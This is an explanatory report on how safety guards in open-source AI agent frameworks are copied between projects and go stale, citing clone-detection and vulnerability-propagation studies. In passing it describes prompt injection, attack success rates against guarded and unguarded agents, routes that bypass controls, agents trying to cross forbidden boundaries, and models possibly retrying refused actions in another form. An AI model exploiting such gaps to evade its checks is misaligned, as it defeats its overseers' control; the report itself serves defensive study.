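# How safety guard code spreads across open-source AI agent frameworks and goes stale

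## What guard code is and how a copy can go stale

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and fetch web pages. An agent framework is the software that connects the model to its tools and runs them in a loop. Finished agent programs, which their makers often call harnesses, count as frameworks too. Frameworks contain guard code, meaning code, configuration or prompt text that should block a harmful action, limit it, or send it to a person for approval. Much of this software is open source, so a developer who needs a guard can copy one from another project. The copy may later go stale, meaning that it stops protecting anyone even though nobody has changed it. This can happen because the original may have been fixed since it was copied, or because the model, the machine or the danger may no longer be the one the guard's author had in mind.

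### Where guards sit

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a source-code study of eleven agent programs, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. Suppose a user asks such an agent to clear out old build files. The framework sends the model the user's message along with instructions, project files and a list of tools, and the model replies with a proposed delete command. Nothing on the disk has changed yet. The reply "is a request, not a decision" (Joshi, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, 2026). The framework checks the command, and if it passes, a tool runs it and the result is added to the text the model reads on its next turn.

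Most guards sit at that check. The simplest is a denylist, which forbids what is on the list and permits everything else. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has twelve patterns for commands it blocks regardless of settings (wiping the whole disk, formatting a drive, shutting the machine down) and 47 more for commands it treats as dangerous. ToolRegistry Hub's developers based the denylist for their ready-made command tool on a survey of six other coding tools, according to the tool's documentation, *Bash Tool*.

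With an allowlist, the program permits only what is listed and blocks everything else, or at least asks the user about it. OpenAI's Codex CLI has rules of this kind, and a rule's author can include examples of commands that must or must not match, which the program tests when it loads the file. Security engineers have long preferred to block by default. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) cites Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote in 1975 that access should rest on "permission rather than exclusion". Joshi prefers allowlists because a denylist lets through any syntax its author didn't think of, while under an allowlist the same oversight leads to an extra question for the user.

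Both kinds do measurable good. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, switched guards on and off in leading coding agents while the agents worked through tasks with planted traps. Allowlists cut the attacks' success rate by 48.1 percentage points and lowered the share of task checks passed by 1.5. Denylists cut attacks by 40.4 points, and the agents passed 5.2 points more of the task checks. (The tasks differed, so these figures do not rank the two.)

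Path and network checks examine where an action would take effect. OpenCode, which has no denylist of dangerous commands, works out which files a file-handling command would touch and asks for approval before running one that would reach outside the project folder. Network checks similarly examine the addresses an agent may contact. In the strictest versions, the operating system enforces the limits by confining the command in a sandbox.

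Another group of guards screens text. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or project file in the hope that the model will follow them. Hermes searches the project notes it loads for known injection patterns and rejects the whole file if it finds one. Other detectors compute a score and block anything above a threshold. Zhu and colleagues confirmed an injection filter in only 4 of the 40 coding agents they surveyed, though the evidence was inconclusive for another 23.

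Some frameworks use a separate classifier model to make the judgement. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, a model that screens inputs and outputs. Codex CLI uses a reviewer model to examine the exact action planned, and refuses the action if the review times out or is garbled.

With approval prompts, a person decides whether an agent may act. When Zhu and colleagues set agents to skip approval, the attack success rate rose from 29.2% to 95.6%. A second model stood in for the person in that experiment, so the result supports having an approval check but doesn't show how carefully people read the prompts.

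The last kind of guard is safety rules in the prompt, which are only text. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file and placed a filter in front of the service that three of them used. Agents tried to cross a forbidden boundary in 5 of the 90 steps behind the filter, three times without the file and twice with it. The filter blocked every attempt. Five attempts are too few to show whether the file discourages agents from trying, and Dhuri concludes only that it "acted as advice".

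### Clones, copies and the route a fix takes

Software researchers call two pieces of code clones when they are identical or similar, whether or not anybody copied anything. Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, point out that it is hard to tell afterwards which piece is the original. Some clones arise by accident because programmers who use the same interface for similar jobs end up writing similar lines. A copy is a clone known to derive from earlier code, and its upstream is the project that code came from.

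Here is a guard against deleting anything outside a project folder:

```python
if not target.startswith(project):
    raise Blocked("outside the project folder")
```

The first line tests whether the path the agent wants to delete begins with the path of the project folder. If it does not, the second line stops the action. Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, set out the four standard types of clone, which look like this for the two lines above:

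- Type 1, identical: another project has the same two lines, with different spacing or an added comment.
- Type 2, renamed: the lines have the same structure, but `target` has become `path` and the error message has new wording.
- Type 3, edited: someone has added, removed or changed a statement, for instance by writing a log entry before the error.
- Type 4, same behaviour in different code: a version splits both paths into folder names and compares them one at a time.

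The clone types also apply to guards that are not code. *The Vision of Software Clone Management* (2020) argues that definitions of clones must cover every kind of artifact, and a paragraph of safety rules with only the product name changed can reasonably be called a Type 2 clone. However, clone detectors usually ignore anything shorter than 6 to 15 lines, or 30 to 100 tokens (the words and symbols of a programming language), because very short matches are mostly coincidence. The deletion guard has two lines and fewer than twenty tokens, so an ordinary clone survey would miss it.

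Developers reuse code in several ways, and for guards the important difference is whether upstream fixes arrive automatically. They do not reach a pasted snippet automatically, and often nothing in the new project records that the code has an upstream. Vendoring means placing a third party's code inside one's own repository. Codex CLI vendors Bubblewrap, a sandboxing program for Linux, so a fix to Bubblewrap reaches Codex users only after the Codex developers bring it in and publish a release. A fork is a copy of a whole project that is then developed separately. Its maintainers have to merge upstream fixes themselves. The shared history makes this easier, but the work grows as the two versions diverge.

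Only a declared dependency can receive a corrected version through a routine install or update, because the project names the package it needs and a package manager fetches it. This works only if the declaration accepts newer versions. A developer who pins one exact version won't get the fix until they change the pin, much as vendored code stays the same until someone updates it.

### What the deletion guard takes for granted

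The developer who wrote those two lines might run one particular model on a Linux laptop and sit at the keyboard while it works. The guard may work well there, but that depends on several conditions that don't appear in the code.

Some concern the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If the agent deletes files through a dedicated tool, the guard receives a path. If the agent has a general command tool, the framework receives "only a command string" (Anthropic, *Agent Harness Design*, 2026) and must work out which path the command would delete. The guard can fail if the framework misreads the command. Joshi's rule is that a command may run without asking for approval only if the framework reads every character exactly as every supported shell would, but Joshi's own framework turned out not to meet this rule.

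The operating system matters because the guard compares paths by name. A link inside the project can lead to a file outside it, and systems differ in how they write paths and whether they distinguish capital from lowercase letters. A guard that first resolves each path to its real location relies on fewer assumptions about these details.

Whoever wrote the guard assumed that the model deletes things in the way the guard watches for and won't try again after a refusal. Joshi leaves open whether models retry a refused action in another form, and recommends including in every refusal its source and a statement that the action did not happen.

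Many versions of this guard ask the user instead of refusing. This relies on someone being present, reading the path and knowing what it contains. No such person is there when a scheduled job runs at night, so Joshi thinks the framework should refuse immediately in that case and give the reason.

The guard also assumes a likely cause of harm. Blocking deletions only outside the project folder makes sense if the worry is a careless command that reaches the user's photographs. Everything inside the folder can still be deleted, which a developer with backups may accept. A threat model states which accidents or attackers a guard is meant to stop and which it is not. The one implied here covers little beyond accidents that affect files outside the project.

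### Four ways to go stale

Each of these conditions can fail after the copy is made, and the code itself can turn out to have been wrong.

The two-line guard is wrong. If a folder called `project-old` sits next to `project`, its path begins with the same characters, so the guard treats it as part of the project. Joshi lists this mistake among the corner cases in code that decides which folders to trust. The fix is to compare whole folder names. If upstream makes that fix and the copy stays as it was, the copy has the same fault it had when somebody pasted it, but the fault is now publicly known. Roy and Cordy advise checking every similar fragment once a bug turns up in one of them. The fix makes this harder because the corrected guard no longer matches the old copies, so a search for exact duplicates has to use the old version instead of the current upstream code.

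Second, a copy can go stale when the model changes. Anthropic describes a framework that cleared the model's working text at intervals because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it neared its length limit. Claude Opus 4.5 did not finish early, so the resets became "dead weight". These resets were not a guard, and leaving them in was fairly harmless. A guard fitted to an older model's habits could miss what a newer model does, which would be worse.

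Prompt rules seem especially prone to going stale. In Dhuri's experiment, adding the same rules file lowered Codex CLI's score on hidden tests of its work from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks, and Codex CLI followed the one that the other agents did not. The experiment shows that the same text can have quite different effects in different agents. It does not establish that the model caused the difference, because each agent combined its own model with its own framework and each task ran only once.

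A guard's setting can also change, most obviously when the guard moves to another framework. Toyoda and colleagues count fifteen paths by which an agent's action can take effect, and their analysis finds that five of them bypass every control placed above the operating system's kernel. Their test workload exercised four of the fifteen. A deletion guard in the command tool, for example, does not cover a job that the agent hands to the system's scheduler. Permission settings can also lose their effect when they move between tools. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, translated one set of permission declarations into the formats of seven coding tools. Claude Code rejects tools outside the declared list, whereas Windsurf and Kiro do little or nothing to enforce the list.

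A developer can also copy a guard without the setting that turns it on. Of the 205 guards and related settings that Zhu and colleagues confirmed across 40 agents, 109 were off until a user enabled them. The Hermes developers wrote one assumption about the agent's environment into the code. Hermes skips its dangerous-command check inside a container, which keeps damage away from the host machine, and restores the check when the container gains access to a folder on the host.

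Finally, the threat can change while the model and setting stay the same. If the laptop's owner starts letting the agent read web pages, the danger now includes a stranger who wants the project's files deleted or sent somewhere. The guard still works as written, but it has become stale because its users rely on it for more than it was written to do. Partly for this reason, Pi's developers leave a built-in sandbox out of their deliberately minimal agent. They argue that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Copying probably makes this misunderstanding more likely, since the threat model is rarely copied along with the code.

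### How much of this anyone has measured

Few studies measure copied guards directly, and there seems to be no published count of them across agent frameworks. The closest is Madatha's study of configuration files in 10,008 public GitHub repositories. After an adjustment for forks, 10.1% of the files were exact duplicates of a file in another repository, and in 75.5% of matching pairs the two files belonged to different organisations. However, most of the files studied were automated build workflows (24,436, compared with 6,145 agent configuration files), and only 31 of the agent files declared any permissions. The study is good evidence that developers copy configuration, but it contains almost nothing about guards.

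Much of the case that copied guards go stale is therefore inferred from research on other copied code, which has measured how often fixes fail to reach the copies. The inference seems fairly safe for path checks and denylists, because they are ordinary code and their protective purpose does not make fixes more likely to reach copies. It is less safe for prompt rules and classifier thresholds, because their effect depends on a model, and the older research on code clones did not cover that dependence.

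## What happens to software after it is copied

Much of the early literature on code clones treats duplication as bad practice, because anyone who fixes a mistake in one copy has to remember to fix every other copy. Two studies of copies within a single program, from 2008 and 2009, reached conclusions about how much damage this does that look hard to reconcile. Later researchers studied copies that pass between projects, which is the usual case for agent guards.

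### Does copying do harm?

In *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2017, first published in 2009), Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues looked for clones that had come to differ. They ran a clone detector on five systems in regular use: three C# programs at the reinsurer Munich Re, a 17-year-old Cobol system at a life insurer, and an open-source Java program called Sysiphus. The detector searched for passages of at least ten statements (twenty in Cobol) that matched apart from a few edits. They discarded false matches by hand and showed the remaining groups of differing clones to each system's developers, who said whether the difference was deliberate and, if not, whether it was a fault.

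The five systems contained an estimated 1,427 groups of clones, and in 724 of them the members differed. The developers judged 203 of these differences to be unintentional, and 107 of those 203 to be faults. Seventeen of the faults could crash the program or lose data, 44 changed something a user might notice, and 46 had no visible effect. In Sysiphus, for example, someone had added a check for a missing value to one copy but not the other, so the other could still crash.

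Only 28% of the differences were unintended, and roughly half of those were faults. The fault count is probably too low, since the researchers treated every doubtful case as deliberate and harmless, and the Cobol developers rated only 68 of their 151 groups. *On the relationship of inconsistent software clones and faults* (2016), a later study of three Java systems, reports a similar rate, with faults in 17% of the edited clones. Juergens and colleagues also argue that mismatched clones contain more faults than ordinary code. This claim is weaker because they compared their figure of 48 faults per thousand lines with a published range of 0.1 to 50, not with other code from the same systems.

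The Cobol system had the lowest rate of unintended differences. Its maintainers told the researchers that they routinely searched for duplicates, which may explain the low rate.

Kapser and Godfrey (2008), in *“Cloning considered harmful” considered harmful*, argued that copying is often a sound decision. A developer who needs a driver for a new device, for instance, may do better to copy a similar device's driver than to modify it, because the existing driver works and changes to it are hard to test on the old hardware. Kapser and Godfrey described eleven such patterns of copying, some good and some bad, and checked how often each occurred in the Apache web server and the Gnumeric spreadsheet. They ran a clone detector with minimum match lengths of 30 and 60 tokens, drew random samples, and discarded the false matches. One of the two then judged whether each of the remaining 293 groups of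 copied code made the program easier or harder to maintain.

Their abstract puts the share of good clones at "as many as 71%", the highest of four results. That figure is for the sample of shorter clones in Apache. The others were 42% for longer Apache clones, 33% for shorter Gnumeric clones and 57% for longer Gnumeric clones. Only one person judged the clones, so there is no way to tell how far another expert would have agreed.

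A pasted guard fits two of Kapser and Godfrey's patterns, which they rated very differently. The Apache sample included 12 short, repeated checks on whether a command was safe to run in the current context. They rated all 12 as good, because readers could learn from each check that the function was security-sensitive, which the documentation did not mention. Across the four samples, they rated 25 of the 33 snippets pasted without changes as harmful, usually because a single shared function would have worked instead.

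The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kapser and Godfrey judged whether the duplication made sense as a design choice, and did not check whether fixes had reached every copy. They would expect most differences between clones to be deliberate, as Juergens and colleagues found. They say that someone has to keep track of related clones so that fixes can reach them, and praise Linux developers who name the file they copied a driver from.

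A developer can search a single program for other copies of a piece of code. Nobody can do that across all separate projects, and the person who fixes the original usually does not know who copied it. The same habits therefore probably do more harm between projects than within them.

### Snippets from Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is a good place to study how code passes between strangers. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues extracted 4,019 security-related snippets, such as code for encryption or network connections, from the site's Android discussions. They labelled 1,360 by hand as secure or insecure and trained a classifier to sort the rest. In a test, about nine in ten of the snippets the classifier flagged were insecure, and it missed 19 of the 84 insecure ones. They then searched 1.3 million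 free apps from Google Play for matching code.

Of these apps, 15.4% contained at least one of the security snippets, and nearly all of that group, 196,403 apps, contained an insecure one. Most of them, 180,388 apps, contained the same insecure snippet. An app normally checks a server's certificate to make sure it has reached the right server, but this snippet replaces the check with empty methods, so the app accepts any certificate. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of all the apps. The result is better evidence of how widely one insecure snippet can spread than of how often developers copy insecure code.

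A match also does not prove that the developer took the code from Stack Overflow. Of the apps with an insecure network snippet, 182,659 matched code in a question and 22,040 code in an answer. People who ask questions presumably post code they already have, so some of it was probably circulating before it was posted there.

Popularity was a poor sign of security. Snippets with higher scores and more views appeared in more apps, and insecure answers with a security warning had a higher average score (15.5) than those without one (6.2). A developer who picks a guard because many other projects use it could likewise end up with insecure code.

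Fischer and colleagues studied code that was insecure when developers copied it. *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software Security* (Jallow, Schilling and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when someone improves a snippet after others have copied it. This can be measured because Stack Overflow keeps every version of a post. Jallow and colleagues searched 11,479 popular GitHub projects for 1.5 million snippets, each with at least two versions and at least ten lines long. When several snippets matched the same code, they chose the most likely source, mainly by date, similarity and popularity. This procedure picked the right post 96.5% of the time on a set of files whose developers had named their source.

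Jallow and colleagues found 2,405 outdated snippet versions in 2,109 projects, and no sign that developers followed revisions to the snippets. Most of the revisions probably had nothing to do with security. The researchers confirmed a security fix for 26 of the outdated versions, and 43 projects, about 0.4% of those they searched, were missing one of these fixes. The true figure may be higher, since they could find a fix only if someone had mentioned it in a comment or an edit note. Other developers had forked those 43 projects 1,085 times on average.

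After a project copied an insecure snippet from Stack Overflow, an average of 1,060 days passed before anybody posted a warning there, and another 296 days before someone corrected the snippet. The search software Apache Lucene-Solr copied one such snippet in January 2012, and the fix appeared in March 2021. Reading every comment on that post in 2012 would not have revealed the problem, because nobody had posted a warning yet.

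These rates may all be out of date. The apps that Fischer and colleagues searched date from 2015 and 2016. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, recommend treating Stack Overflow as data that changes over time when interpreting older studies.

### Exact copies across open source

*File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) measured copying on a much larger scale. It used World of Code, an archive of public repositories that links each version of a file to the projects and commits (recorded changes) that contain it. The archive identifies each file version by a fingerprint calculated from its content, so projects that share a fingerprint contain the same file, byte for byte.

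He and colleagues listed the roughly 2.2 billion fingerprints that occur in more than one project. They then drew a random 0.1% of all commits and kept those that added a file that already existed elsewhere. After merging duplicate records of the same change and removing damaged data, they had 690,500 copy events. To identify the project each file came from, they scored the candidates on factors such as age, popularity and whether the owner's name resembled the author's. One of them checked 502 files by hand and found that the method had identified the right project for 89.5%.

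A language model sorted the events into thirteen categories and agreed with human coders on 82% of a test sample. The largest category, with 29% of events, contains coincidences and machine-generated files, where nobody deliberately copied anything.

For every event, the researchers searched the commit message, any linked discussion and part of the file for a pointer to a specific source, such as a web address or repository name. They found a pointer in 4.25% of events. In 1.97% of events, the pointer also identified a version, which a maintainer needs to tell whether the copy is out of date. Coincidental matches lower these figures slightly. Without them, about 5.5% of copies have a recorded origin, based on the results for each category. The search could also have missed a note deep inside a long file. One of the researchers checked 50 events in which the search had found no pointer and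 confirmed that 88% had none.

These are the results of He and colleagues for the categories closest to guard code:

| Kind of copy | Share of events | Origin recorded | Version recorded | Median age of content when copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and algorithms | 4.0% | 2.16% | 1.08% | 141 days |
| Configuration and infrastructure | 11.4% | 3.73% | 1.26% | 91 days |
| Vendored dependencies | 7.0% | 10.46% | 2.25% | 107 days |
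| Fork maintenance | 8.1% | 10.30% | 8.85% | 7 days |
| All events | 100% | 4.25% | 1.97% | 155 days |

The category closest to pasted guard code is logic and algorithms, which covers ad hoc copying of a few files of self-contained code, such as a utility function, rather than a whole library. He and colleagues found a recorded origin for only 2.16% of these copies. If another project fixed a mistake in its path check, a maintainer who had copied that check would probably find no record that their code came from there. The comparison is loose, because the category includes every sort of utility and the researchers did not count guards separately. Permission settings and similar guards would probably fall under configuration, where origins were recorded only slightly more often.

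The median of 155 days is the age of the file's content when it was copied, not how far the copy has fallen behind since. In 38.5% of events, the content was more than a year old. He and colleagues call such copies stale, but a file can also be a year old because nobody has needed to change it. The median was 2 days where the commit belonged to a pull request (a proposed change that others can review before it goes in) and 175 days otherwise. Only 4.8% of events had a pull request. Review might make people copy fresher code, or projects that review changes might follow their upstreams more closely.

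Developers often copy code for reasons that make later updates awkward. He et al. found 3,912 commits whose text appeared to explain the copying, and labelled the reason given in each. In 57% of the commits with a usable reason, the developer was carrying patches between related projects. In another 23%, the developer had embedded or patched outside code because upstream was broken, slow or unresponsive. This reason accounted for 70% of the vendored copies. Someone who copies a guard because upstream would not fix it may well have altered it, so a later upstream correction may no longer fit.

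### Whether fixes reach the copies

Vulnerable files are too rare to show up reliably in a 0.1% sample, so He and colleagues built a separate dataset to study fixes. For each file that developers had corrected in response to one of 15,732 published vulnerabilities, they searched the whole archive for commits that had copied the version from just before the correction. They found 17,314 such commits, and 80% of those with a severity score were rated high or critical.

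According to their results, the fix later reached between 47% and 84% of these copies. This range is not a margin of error. It comes from two different tests of what counts as a fix. Under the strict test, the exact corrected file must later appear in the project. Under the permissive test, it is enough that someone later changed the vulnerable file. Suppose that the two-line deletion guard from the previous section has a file of its own, that four projects copy this file, and that upstream then corrects the faulty comparison of folder names:

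- Project A takes the corrected file as it is. Both tests count the copy as fixed.
- Project B rewrites the comparison by hand and keeps its own error message. The guard now works, but only the permissive test counts it.
- Project C rewords the error message and changes nothing else. The guard is still wrong, but the permissive test counts it as fixed.
- Project D never touches the file, and neither test counts it.

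The share is 47.3% under the strict test and 83.7% under the permissive test. The true share lies somewhere between and cannot be determined more precisely from the data. The remaining 2,827 copies, about 16%, showed no later change to the vulnerable file.

The median repair delay of 640 days should be read with similar care. He and colleagues could calculate it only for the 13,585 copies where they could date both the upstream fix and a later change to the vulnerable file. The median therefore leaves out every copy like Project D's, and including them would make the typical delay longer. It also counts copies like Project C's, where the change recorded as a repair did not fix the vulnerability.

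Even when maintainers adopt a fix quickly, it can take much longer to reach the projects that depend on their software. GDAL, a library for geographic data, contains a copy of the image library LibTIFF. GDAL's maintainers added one LibTIFF security fix to their copy after 3 days, but the fix took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL.

Exact matching misses a lot of copying. It misses a copy if a developer renames a variable, reformats the file or adds a licence notice before committing it. It also misses a function pasted into another file, and developers probably copy short guards this way more often than as whole files. Each edit resets the apparent age of the content, so the ages in the table are lower bounds.

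The vulnerability figures therefore cover very little ad hoc code. Vendored dependencies make up 88% of the 17,314 copies and fork maintenance another 10%, which leaves 400 copies for all other categories. Fixes reached between 63% and 85% of those 400, with a median delay of 267 days. This looks better than the overall result, but the group is too small and mixed to provide a reliable estimate for pasted guards.

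### Orphan vulnerabilities and forks

Researchers call a flaw an orphan vulnerability when the original project has fixed it but copies of the code still contain it. He et al. describe one in Point Cloud Library, which included code from the compression library zlib. The copy went without zlib's patch for nearly nine years. No file in the project declared that the code came from zlib, so a scanner that reads declared dependencies could not connect the published warning to the copy.

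*Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage* (Reid, Eng and colleagues, 2021) followed three such flaws through World of Code. For a flaw in the compression library LZ4, the researchers found 36,284 projects that still had a vulnerable version and 12,042 that had moved to a corrected one. Another 7,443 had changed the file in a way the researchers could not classify. For a flaw in the emulator QEMU, they found 3,767 vulnerable projects and 21 corrected ones, and for one in the operating system RIOT, 1,113 vulnerable projects and 1 corrected one.

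These numbers overstate the danger. Many of the vulnerable projects were old forks that nobody seemed to maintain or use, and the method assumed that every version before the fix had the flaw. Still, some of the forks were recent and had recent comments. Unfixed forks of RIOT often had features that upstream lacked, which gives developers a reason to adopt an abandoned fork that still has the old flaws.

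Actively maintained forks seem to receive fixes more often than vendored copies. He and colleagues found that fixes reached between 71% and 86% of the copies that developers had made while maintaining forks, compared with between 44% and 83% of vendored copies. The lower figures differ much more than the upper ones, so the clearest difference is that fork maintainers more often take upstream's corrected file unchanged. Developers also record a version most often in forks, largely because they cite the upstream commit when they carry a patch over.

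Delays in forks were still long, with a median of 508 days compared with 677 for vendored copies. Shared history makes a fix easier to merge, but someone still has to notice it. Ramkisoen and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, measured a median lag of 27 weeks between variants of the same software. The two studies used different samples and methods, but in both the typical fix arrived at least six months late.

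### Declared dependencies also lag

Projects that depend on a package can also be slow to adopt its security fixes, so it would be misleading to compare copies with dependencies that are always up to date. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 published vulnerabilities in Maven, a package system for Java, from the upstream fix to the projects that depended on the affected package. Of the 1,677 adoptions of a fixed version that could be dated, 85.3% came only after the vulnerability had become public in the US government's database, and half of those came more than 88 days after that. Some of the delay was upstream, since 17.9% of the vulnerabilities whose full history was available had no fixed release when they became public.

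Projects adopted fixes much faster when they had set up Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes dependency updates, to propose every new version. The median time from the fixed release to adoption was 10.4 days in these projects, compared with 110.6 days where there was no sign of Dependabot. Only 8.5% of the adoptions happened with these version updates in place. Projects that set up the tool may also be more careful in other ways, so it may not explain the whole difference.

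The two studies are not directly comparable, though even 110 days is far shorter than 640. Hasan and colleagues covered a single package system, and their 1,677 adoptions are under 4% of the cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable version. They also measured from the release of the fixed version, while He and colleagues measured from the fix itself.

Hasan and colleagues read a sample of 171 pull requests and issues through which projects had adopted a fixed version, and only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. Most of these projects received the fix because they were updating anyway. A declared dependency can therefore protect a developer who has never heard of the flaw. With a copied guard, somebody has to hear about the flaw and also know that the project contains the affected code, which is hard to know because developers seldom record where they copied code from.

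### From copied code to copied guards

Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often handle money, provide some evidence that developers copy protective code on a large scale. Kondo and colleagues compared 33,073 Ethereum contracts with OpenZeppelin, a library of standard parts, and found that developers reused SafeMath, which performs arithmetic safely, more than any other file in the library. Khan, David and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with a different method in *Code Cloning in Smart Contracts on the Ethereum Platform*. Nobody can correct a contract once it is running, so a faulty copy of a safety function stays faulty until the contract's owner publishes a new one and users move to it.

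Their replication also shows how much a count of copies depends on the unit compared. Kondo and colleagues had compared whole files and classed 79.2% of the contracts as clones. When Khan and colleagues compared individual functions in the same contracts, the share of clones was 30.1%. Counting copied guards in agent frameworks by file could easily give a very different result from counting them by function.

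Guards that are ordinary code should have the same problems of missing records and slow fixes, and their flaws may be even less likely to be reported publicly. Each of the 17,314 vulnerable copies contained a flaw with a public identifier, and most had a severity score. But a developer who adds a missing command to a denylist may see the change as a routine improvement and not announce it. Even among the published Maven vulnerabilities, 43% of the fixes had no public information linking them to a vulnerability.

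Guard failures are also harder to notice. When a copy lacks a check for a missing value, the program eventually crashes and somebody investigates. A guard that has stopped recognising dangerous commands looks just like one that has had nothing to block, until a harmful action gets through.

The larger gap is that nearly all of this research starts from a known mistake: a published vulnerability, a warning on Stack Overflow, or a difference that a developer recognised as a fault. When a guard goes stale because the model, the setting or the threat has changed, there may be no bug report and no fix to pass on. The figures of 47%, 84% and 640 days do not cover such cases.

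For the same reason, comparing a copied guard with its upstream version only partly shows whether the guard still works. A project may have had good reasons to change its copy, as the developers in the study by Juergens and colleagues usually did. A copy can also match the latest upstream version exactly while both are stale.

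## How copying works among agent projects

The leading coding agents do not share a library for their guards, so one corrected release cannot reach all of them. Barbaste and colleagues checked the declared dependencies of the eleven programs they studied and searched about four million lines of source for LangChain, AutoGen and a dozen or so other general-purpose libraries for building agents. None of the eleven is built on such a library. Each team wrote its own loop and tool list, and mostly its own guards.

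Anthropic's sandbox is a partial exception, because it is a reusable component that Claude Code's users can switch on and Pi's users can add as an extension. The eleven are also well-known products, and smaller projects may well build on LangChain and get fixes from it. Between the leading agents, though, guards mostly have to be copied in some way, and the record this leaves depends a good deal on the method.

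### Forks, wrappers and ports

Alibaba's Qwen Code is a fork of Google's Gemini CLI, so it began with Gemini CLI's guards. As long as a fork keeps the shared commit history, anyone can look up where its guards came from and when the two projects separated. In May 2026, Google announced that a closed-source program, Antigravity CLI, would succeed Gemini CLI. If Google fixes a guard only in the new program, Qwen Code's maintainers will have no public change to merge.

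Developers can also build a product around an existing agent. NVIDIA's NemoClaw is software for running OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with access to its user's files and accounts. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared the defences of the two in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* and found that NemoClaw inherits OpenClaw's permission mechanisms unchanged. These mechanisms limit which tools each subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) may use, and let the user allow or refuse particular tools, commands and file paths. NemoClaw adds one protection by running the agent's main process and its tools under separate operating-system user accounts.

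NemoClaw also inherits the gaps. In both products, a skill can carry a list of allowed tools, but the list only lets those tools run without asking, and every other tool stays available. In tests with 406 attack tasks and five models, attacks succeeded on average 53.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 51.7% on NemoClaw. Malicious plugins, which run as ordinary code inside the main process, succeeded every time on both. The average was 34.9% on SeClaw, another OpenClaw derivative, partly because it does not load plugins that come with skills.

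Niu and colleagues did not measure how long an OpenClaw fix takes to reach NemoClaw. A fix probably reaches NemoClaw more easily than it reaches a fork, because NemoClaw runs OpenClaw itself and its maintainers can move to a newer version.

A port rewrites a program in another language. Claw Code is a community port to Python and Rust of Claude Code, which Anthropic wrote in TypeScript. Its developers worked from source code that became public in March 2026. A port can carry over every rule in a guard without copying any of the original text. A search for exact copies will miss such a guard, and developers have to rewrite any upstream fix in the new language. A path check may also behave differently when it relies on another language's path functions. Barbaste and colleagues based their description of Claw Code on announcements and repository data, not its source, so they do not show which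 of Claude Code's guards were carried over.

### Copied tools

Agents also depend on tools that other people wrote. Many come as MCP servers, programs that offer tools to any agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. In *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for clones among 7,508 repositories of MCP servers and 1,353 of agent skills from public marketplaces. They removed comments, spacing, build files and bundled dependencies, dropped repositories with fewer than 50 tokens, and gave each pair of repositories two similarity scores from 0 to 100.

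One of the scores, Jaccard similarity, compares vocabulary. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the sets of distinct tokens in two repositories, the score is

$$J = 100 \times \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{|T_i \cup T_j|}$$

If two repositories contain 100 distinct tokens between them and share 80, they score 80, regardless of token order. The other score comes from ssdeep, a program that fingerprints code piece by piece, so repositories with long stretches of code in common get similar fingerprints even if the rest differs.

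Both scores can be high merely because two developers started from the same standard setup code. Kim and colleagues therefore drew 20 pairs at random from each score range and read them. They called a pair a clone only if the repositories shared substantial working logic, such as the way they handle logins or run commands. These are the results for pairs of MCP repositories by different developers:

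| Score range | Pairs by Jaccard | Clones in sample | Pairs by ssdeep | Clones in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 758 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 517 | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| 60–80 | 9,054 | 6 of 20 | 2,194 | 9 of 20 |
| 40–60 | 107,481 | 5 of 20 | 4,403 | 3 of 20 |
| 20–40 | 1,033,069 | 0 of 20 | 1,584 | 1 of 20 |
| 0–20 | 28,034,862 | 0 of 20 | 29,176,526 | 0 of 20 |

The samples are small, so the percentages are rough. The 95% confidence interval is 39% to 78% for the top Jaccard range and 64% to 95% for the top ssdeep range.

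Kim and colleagues call tool cloning "pervasive and severe", which seems too strong for these numbers. The top-scoring pairs involve 441 MCP repositories by Jaccard and 391 by ssdeep, or 5% to 6% of the total, and some of those pairs are not clones. There could be many more clones at middling scores, since a quarter of the sampled pairs with Jaccard scores from 40 to 60 were clones and many pairs fall in that range. But the number of pairs is a poor measure of how many repositories are involved, because the largest group of linked repositories had 38 members and could produce up to 703 pairs.

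The study is reasonable evidence that developers reuse each other's working tool code, but it provides little evidence about guards. Both scores describe whole repositories, so neither would reveal a ten-line path check shared by two otherwise different servers. A high score also doesn't show which repository came first.

### Copied skills and settings

Skills are easier to trace because every skill has a SKILL.md file, which developers often copy whole. In GitSkills, a dataset of skills on GitHub, half of all SKILL.md files are exact copies of others. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the dataset to work out when each copy arrived.

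Seddik cloned the repositories, leaving out forks, and read the git history of every SKILL.md file first committed since October 2025. Seddik counted a repository's first commit of a skill as an adoption and used the commit dates to order the copies. This produced 2,193,119 dated adoptions. To find out who had copied from whom, Seddik took commits that added at least ten skills and looked for another repository that already held at least half of the added skills that existed elsewhere.

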